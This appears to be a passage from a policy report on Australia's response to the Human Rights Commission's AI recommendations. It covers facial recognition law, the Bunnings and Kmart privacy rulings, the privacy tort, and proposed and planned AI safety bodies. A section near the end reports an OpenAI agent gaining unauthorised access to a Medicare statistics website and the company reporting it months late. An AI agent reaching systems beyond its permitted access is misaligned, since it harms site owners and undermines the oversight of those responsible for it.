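| Base-level | A bank offers face login as an alternative to a password | Impact assessment, notice, consent and a technical standard |
| Elevated | An agency uses a face match to help decide who gets a welfare payment | All of the above, plus human review, staff training and a duty of care |
| High | A system tracks people in a public street | Prohibited unless an exception applies |

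The impact assessment goes further than the one in recommendation 2 of the Final Report, because it would be compulsory for business as well as government and go on a public register. Users of a base-level system could usually rely on the developer's assessment. Davis and colleagues also wanted to remove the Privacy Act's exemptions for small businesses and political parties when they use facial recognition. Shops and services would generally have to offer people who declined a scan another way in, on similar terms.

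Davis and colleagues preferred the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), as the enforcer. It would be able to change risk ratings and hear complaints, and companies that failed to complete an assessment would face civil penalties. But Davis and colleagues accepted that checking every assessment would cost too much. Some companies would therefore rate the risk of their own systems too low, and nobody would notice until there was a complaint or an audit.

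The ban on high-risk systems has exceptions for academic research, uses the regulator has approved, and law enforcement. Police could use high-risk systems to investigate serious crimes, but could not treat a match as the only proof of identity. They would need a "face warrant" from a judge or a similar independent authority to scan the public live or routinely. Supporters of a full ban would still object, since a warrant would permit the live scanning they want to outlaw.

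The Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy group, welcomed the proposal in *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law* and urged the Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, to act. One of its senior lawyers had sat on the project's reference group, as had a New South Wales police executive, a Home Affairs official and a policy director from Microsoft. Santow's team had therefore consulted likely opponents, but their membership does not show that their organisations endorsed the result.

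The clearest official response to the model law came in February 2023, in the Attorney-General's Department's review of the Privacy Act. According to the Human Technology Institute (2023), the review referred positively to the model law and endorsed its risk assessment approach in principle, so the model law had a traceable influence on the review. Support from ministers or parliamentary committees is harder to find, and no bill based on the model law appears to have followed.

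### The Identity Verification Services Act

Parliament did pass a narrower law on face matching, the Identity Verification Services Act 2023. It regulates national services that check people's identities against government records, such as passports and driver licences. Most of the face matching the Act allows is one-to-one and requires consent. It permits one-to-many searches only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses.

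These limits fit the Commission's view that one-to-many searches are more dangerous. But the Act covers only particular government services, whereas the model law would cover any use of the technology. The Act does not apply to a shop that scans its customers or a police force that searches its own collection of photographs. It also does not cover software that claims to detect emotions from faces, which Davis and colleagues placed in their most dangerous category.

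The Act partly matches recommendation 19, but this is poor evidence of Santow's influence because the government introduced an earlier identity-matching bill in 2019, before the Commission published its discussion paper. That bill lapsed after widespread criticism.

Recommendation 20 was not adopted. No Australian government appears to have introduced the moratorium or a general law on high-risk facial recognition. South Australia had expanded the technology's use in December 2020, when it began requiring venues with 30 or more gaming machines to use approved facial recognition to identify barred gamblers. The state attached conditions to this use.

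### Bunnings and Kmart

Without a dedicated law, Australia has relied heavily on the Privacy Act to regulate facial recognition. The Act treats face data used for automated identification as sensitive information, which an organisation generally needs consent to collect. In July 2022 the OAIC began investigating the retailers Bunnings and Kmart after the consumer group CHOICE looked into their use of facial recognition.

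The hardware chain Bunnings scanned everyone who entered 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and 2021, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). The system compared hundreds of thousands of customers with a database of people the company considered high-risk. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had breached the Act. She found that customers had not consented and that signs were unclear or missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. She also found that scanning thousands of people was disproportionate to the aim of preventing retail crime.

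On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the finding on consent. The Act lets an organisation collect sensitive information without consent in some situations, such as when it is dealing with suspected unlawful activity. According to Bright Law's *Case note*, the tribunal considered facial recognition a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* stressed that Bunnings had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft.

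Bunnings still lost on two points. The tribunal agreed with Kind that the company had not properly told customers about the scanning and should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, in the words quoted by the OAIC.

The Monash commentary warned of a surveillance free-for-all. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* read the ruling more narrowly, saying the tribunal kept the commissioner's demanding legal test but applied it to different findings of fact. The narrower reading fits the ruling better, though other retailers with records of violent theft now have a precedent to cite. In February, the regulator had not ruled out an appeal. It later published guidance that adopts the tribunal's findings, but OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* still describes the standard as a "high bar".

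Kmart had used the technology in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to detect refund fraud. In September 2025 Kind found that this was unlawful too, because Kmart had scanned every customer to catch a small number of fraudsters and had less intrusive options. Her decision came before the Bunnings ruling, but that ruling would not necessarily help Kmart, because refund fraud is a weaker reason for scanning everyone than violence against staff.

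The model law classed shops as places of extreme vulnerability and specifically barred retailers from using the police exception to prevent losses. Bunnings would therefore normally have needed the regulator's approval before it scanned anyone. Instead, it made its own judgement under the Privacy Act, and the tribunal did not rule until more than four years after the scanning had ended. Prior approval would burden retailers, but it would have spared Bunnings much of this uncertainty.

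These cases do little to restrain police. Under the Privacy Act, federal law enforcement bodies can collect sensitive information without consent when it is reasonably necessary for their functions, and state police forces answer mainly to state law. Existing privacy law has filled the gap least in policing, the Commission's leading example of a high-risk use.

### The right to sue

Recommendation 21 called for a statutory right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Parliament adopted it in November 2024 as part of a first set of Privacy Act reforms, according to *Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy comes into force* (Considine, Kallenbach and colleagues, 2025). The law took effect on 10 June 2025.

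Mondaq's *Statutory tort for serious invasion of privacy* lists what a claimant has to prove:

- The defendant intruded on the claimant's seclusion, misused information about them, or did both.
- A person in the claimant's position would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy.
- The invasion was intentional or reckless.
- It was serious.
- The public interest in the claimant's privacy outweighed any competing public interest.

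The claimant does not have to prove damage. The law exempts journalists, intelligence agencies and people under 18, and it protects law enforcement bodies and other public authorities in defined circumstances. Defences include consent, legal authority and the protection of people or property. The exemption for journalists addresses one objection raised in the Australian Human Rights Commission's consultation, where the broadcaster SBS was among those urging caution. Other critics had warned of more litigation and less innovation.

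Santow deserves little credit for this reform. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the government, had designed a right to sue over privacy in 2014, after law reform bodies in New South Wales and Victoria recommended one. The competition regulator supported the ALRC's proposal in 2019. The review of the Privacy Act then proposed the right in the form the ALRC had recommended.

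The details of the law also suggest that it drew on the ALRC's work. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a broader right that covered negligence and was not limited to intrusion and misuse of information. Parliament followed the ALRC on both points. The Final Report added support to an existing campaign, but Parliament did not adopt its distinctive proposals.

The early cases under the new law have little to do with AI. In October 2025, in *Kurraba Group v Williams*, a New South Wales judge temporarily barred the publication of private wedding photographs. Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025) reports that the case involved an alleged campaign of extortion. The judgment was the first to be published under the law, but it did not finally decide the claim. The restaurateur Maurice Terzini has sued his former wife and Nine Entertainment over private information that Nine broadcast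 and published. Mooney, Austin and Ferrali thought this could be the first substantial case, and it may test the exemption for journalists.

Courts might have developed a similar right without Parliament. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable Right* describes an earlier case in which a judge awarded $30,000 under the common law for an invasion of privacy. Higher courts had yet to confirm that approach, so the statute gave claimants more certainty.

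The Commission expected the right to be a barrier to wide-scale surveillance. Leder and Ferrali point out that people can use it to sue some organisations that the Privacy Act's main principles do not cover. A small shop with facial recognition cameras could be one of them. But a customer scanned for a few seconds would have trouble proving that the invasion was serious, and the shop could argue that preventing violence outweighed the customer's privacy. The customer would also have to know about the scan.

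## The AI Safety Commissioner and the bodies that came later

In recommendations 22 and 23, the Commission proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, whose job would include monitoring how organisations use AI. The office would not have to wait for complaints, which matters because a shopper, for example, cannot complain about a camera they don't know about. Australia has no AI Safety Commissioner, but it now has an AI Safety Institute, and in November 2026 the government announced a regulator for the companies that develop the most advanced AI.

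### What the Commissioner would have done

Under recommendation 22, the AI Safety Commissioner would train existing regulators, monitor the use of AI, advise policy makers and publish guidance on complying with the law. The Australian Human Rights Commission considered support for regulators the most important of these jobs, and gave bank lending as an example. The rules on lending still apply when a bank uses AI to judge who is likely to repay a loan, but a regulator that does not understand the bank's system will have trouble telling whether the bank is following them. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, told the Commission that regulators needed this kind of technical help.

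Under Recommendation 23, the Commissioner would be independent of government in structure, operations and legal mandate, although the government would provide most or all of the funding. The office would have to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people, and would convene an advisory council. The Commission said the office could either join an existing body or stand alone, as Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had done since 2015.

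Recommendation 22 refers only to investigating "developments and trends" in the use of AI, but in the explanation that follows, the Commission proposed a broader power. It wanted the office to be able to investigate or audit AI systems, including their algorithms, in some circumstances, to find and reduce harm to human rights. It expected the office to use this power sparingly. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties had also asked for the office to have authority to impose fines and bans, which the Commission did not recommend. The Digital Industry Group opposed close scrutiny of algorithms because it might expose commercial secrets and deter investment.

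The Commission did not want a single regulator for the whole economy, for much the same reasons it rejected a general AI statute. This was one of the less contentious parts of the proposal. The Commonwealth Bank and Access Now were among those who cautioned against making the office a regulator.

### Should the office also promote innovation?

Some participants in the consultation thought the Commissioner should promote innovation as well as protect rights. Gilbert + Tobin took this view after the Final Report came out. It argued that the office's name and function could entrench public distrust of AI and owed more to film villains such as HAL and the Terminator than to any plan for building trust. It also thought the proposal was inconsistent with the Commission's own argument that trust in AI depends on government, business and the community together.

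The firm preferred Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre brought together people from different sectors, advised government, regulators and industry, and aimed to maximise the benefits of data-driven technology.

The Australian Human Rights Commission had already answered much of this. It agreed that innovation was important, but said many companies had a commercial interest in promoting it, while far fewer bodies concentrated on rights and safety. It considered the national digital strategy the right place for innovation policy. It also expected that protecting rights effectively would encourage investment by creating a stable regulatory environment.

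The two models were more alike than Gilbert + Tobin suggested. The OAIC saw merit in the British centre, and the Commission named it as a source of expertise for the new Commissioner. The main disagreement was over whether the same officials should both promote AI and investigate its harms. KPMG and the University of Technology Sydney saw nothing unusual in combining the two aims, while some academics thought they conflicted.

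Later events support the Commission's reply. The government's 2021 digital strategy was mainly about economic growth, so innovation had plenty of official support without an AI Safety Commissioner to promote it. Australia still has no office dedicated to human rights in AI. The warning about the name is harder to assess because Australia never used it, but "AI safety" soon became a common label for government bodies. The *AI Policy Whitepaper*, which urged the Albanese government to create an AI safety institute, listed Britain, the United States, Singapore and Japan among the countries that already had one.

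### Dangers from the most capable models

Another criticism of a human rights focus is that it gives too little attention to frontier AI, the most advanced models. Someone might use such a model to attack computer systems, or the model might do something its developer never intended. The harm would not necessarily come from a decision about a particular person, so a right to reasons or merits review would be of little use.

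The campaign group Australians for AI Safety has pressed the government to prepare for frontier AI. In the group's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), spokesperson Greg Sadler said Australia's prosperity would depend on how it handled frontier AI. He was arguing for a specialist institute, not criticising Santow, and it is unclear whether anyone has criticised Santow by name on this point. Santow's own view of the dangers of frontier AI is also unclear, because Part C of the Final Report concentrates on AI-informed decisions in areas such as lending and policing.

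Concern about future dangers can go with concern about rights. Effective Altruism ANZ, part of a movement known for its interest in catastrophic risks, made a submission to an earlier round of the consultation. The Australian Human Rights Commission cited it in support of protecting groups at particular risk from AI, such as people with disability.

Recommendation 22 would also have given the Commissioner some scope to work on frontier AI, since the office was to promote "safety" as well as human rights. The office could have monitored the latest models and warned ministers about them. But the Commission did not propose requiring developers to report dangerous incidents. An office that relied mainly on public information and industry cooperation might not have learned of an incident until the developer chose to disclose it.

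### The AI Safety Institute

The Australian Human Rights Commission continued to call for the office in 2023 and 2024, after Santow had left. *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023), its submission on a proposed United Nations digital agreement, also recommended that every country create a statutory body of this kind.

The government instead chose an institute inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced it in November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they said it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The Institute was fully operational by July 2026, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

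Some of the Institute's work resembles what the Commission wanted. According to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, Charlton said the Institute would work directly with government agencies and be key to finding areas that needed more regulation. But it lacks the independence proposed in recommendation 23, because it is part of a department whose minister is also responsible for industry and innovation. In that respect it is closer to what Gilbert + Tobin wanted.

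Business and safety campaigners both supported the Institute, with some reservations. Microsoft Australia's national security officer, Mark Anderson, said independent, expert advice would be critical to making effective AI rules. Australians for AI Safety called the Institute a "great start" but warned that its success would depend on its leadership and keeping to its mission. In its 2019 submission on the Commission's earlier white paper, the Australian Council of Trade Unions had supported a broader body that would protect the full range of human rights, including economic and social rights.

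In April 2026 the Australian Government responded to the Senate committee that had heard the Commission's request for an independent AI Commissioner. *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks, and listed the Institute among the government's other measures.

### The Prime Minister's change of policy

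Charlton defended a similar approach in a speech on 7 July. According to MLex's *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler* (2026), he said the government would pursue AI safety through every relevant agency and regulator. The Commission had also wanted existing regulators to do most of the regulating, but with an independent office to help them. Charlton distinguished everyday harms from frontier risks that could create new kinds of harm, and indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers.

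On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislation to set national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described this as a significant change of policy. Seven months earlier, the government had dropped the mandatory guardrails and chosen to rely on existing law. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft the standards.

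Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests* said that "our values" would be the benchmark for the standards, whereas the Commission had wanted to judge AI by international human rights law. The measures, which were not organised around human rights, included rules on energy use by data centres and protection for artists whose work companies use to train AI. In his speech, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese spoke of attracting frontier AI investment and strengthening national sovereignty, and said no government could "press pause".

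The independent MP Kate Chaney welcomed the new office because it could improve coordination. But she said much of the framework seemed to deal only with physical infrastructure (*Chaney welcomes national approach on AI but says government is still lagging*, 2026).

Ministers published a separate list of safety priorities the following week (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). It had more in common with Santow's agenda. According to Fraser (2026), writing for the ADM+S research centre, it included further privacy reform and a framework for automated government decisions, as well as workplace safety and consumer risks such as surveillance pricing. Fraser welcomed the "renewed energy" in AI policy.

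### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the company sent its warning to a generic public inbox.

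OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The information taken has since become public, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*).

The government commissioned a rapid review. Ministers published its 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but withheld the full report. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review suggested that the government consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by models they have developed.

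### The planned regulator

Albanese announced the new regulator on the same day. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, summarised the government's statement, and So listed the six duties it would impose on frontier AI companies operating in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and reduce major risks
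- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- respond to changes in standards and rules as technology develops

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the regulator would be able to enforce significant penalties, but the government has not said how large they would be. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments.

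So wrote that the government had "established" the regulator, but this was premature because Parliament would first have to pass a law. The six duties are to form part of the wider legislation on AI standards. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* expected the Prime Minister to introduce that legislation early in 2027, but in November EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set a date. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned, and no bill to create it appears to have reached Parliament.

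OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, did not oppose the plan but asked who would do the testing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, wanted the government to set clear requirements for the skills of people who assess high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Finding qualified testers is difficult because AI companies also want to hire people with the expertise to test frontier models.

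Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the standards would improve security. But she thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain, and she saw copyright rules as the main barrier to companies training models there. She linked safety to attracting the industry, much as Gilbert + Tobin had in 2021.

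Santow's view of the plan is unclear. McGuirk, Xinhua and So did not quote him or anyone else from the Human Technology Institute in their reports.

### How the three bodies compare

| | Proposed AI Safety Commissioner | AI Safety Institute | Planned regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support regulators, advise government and issue guidance | Evaluate AI capabilities and help government respond to risks | Enforce safety and security duties |
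| Independence | Independent statutory office | Part of the industry department | Created by legislation; independence from ministers not yet clear |
| Powers | Investigate or audit in some circumstances | Assess models; the planned law would require companies to allow this | Enforce significant penalties |
| Who is covered | Government and business | No duties on companies of its own | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
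| Human rights | Main focus, with safety | No specific role announced | Not named in the six duties |

The Commissioner would have been limited help in the Medicare case. It might have published guidance on controlling AI agents, or audited OpenAI's system afterwards if the breach had affected human rights. But it could not have fined the company for taking three months to report the incident. The planned regulator is better suited to this kind of problem, which supports the complaint that a human rights focus is too narrow.

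The planned regulator would cover only companies that build the most advanced AI models, so it would miss many of the cases that concerned Santow. It would not help a person whose bank refused a loan because of a discriminatory model, and it would not have stopped Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic. Even a small model can do serious harm when an agency uses it to decide who receives a payment.

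The new regulator also departs from the Commission's view that the law should concentrate on how people use AI. It would impose duties on companies because they develop especially capable models, before anyone uses those models for a particular purpose. But it would not be the economy-wide regulator that the Commission rejected. The two offices could coexist, with the new regulator supervising frontier developers and the AI Safety Commissioner helping existing regulators deal with lenders, employers and government agencies.

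The Institute partly matches Recommendation 22 because it does some of the monitoring and advisory work that the Commission wanted. Recommendation 23 was not adopted, since the Institute is not an independent statutory office. The planned regulator does not change either result yet. Even if Parliament creates it as an independent body, it will lack the human rights mandate at the centre of the Commission's proposal.

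### Where the new bodies came from

The evidence that Santow influenced the Institute is weak. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources linked the Institute's work to international AI safety agreements and said it would join an international network of similar institutes. Other countries had created theirs first. Australians for AI Safety traced the domestic campaign for an institute to 2023, two years after the Final Report. The Commission's repeated requests may have helped keep officials' attention on the subject, but the government chose a body much closer to those overseas than to the one Santow had recommended.

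The regulator can be traced even more clearly to the Medicare breach. Its planned duty to report incidents responds directly to the three-month delay, and the rapid review had recommended that the government consider such a duty. The July speeches show that political interest in stronger rules was already growing before the breach became public in September, but they emphasised national security, investment and sovereignty more than the Commission's proposals.

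Ministers had some contact with Santow's circle. Charlton explained the National AI Plan in a keynote speech at the HTI Symposium, apparently run by the Human Technology Institute. He had already helped to publish the plan, so the speech is not evidence that the institute shaped it.
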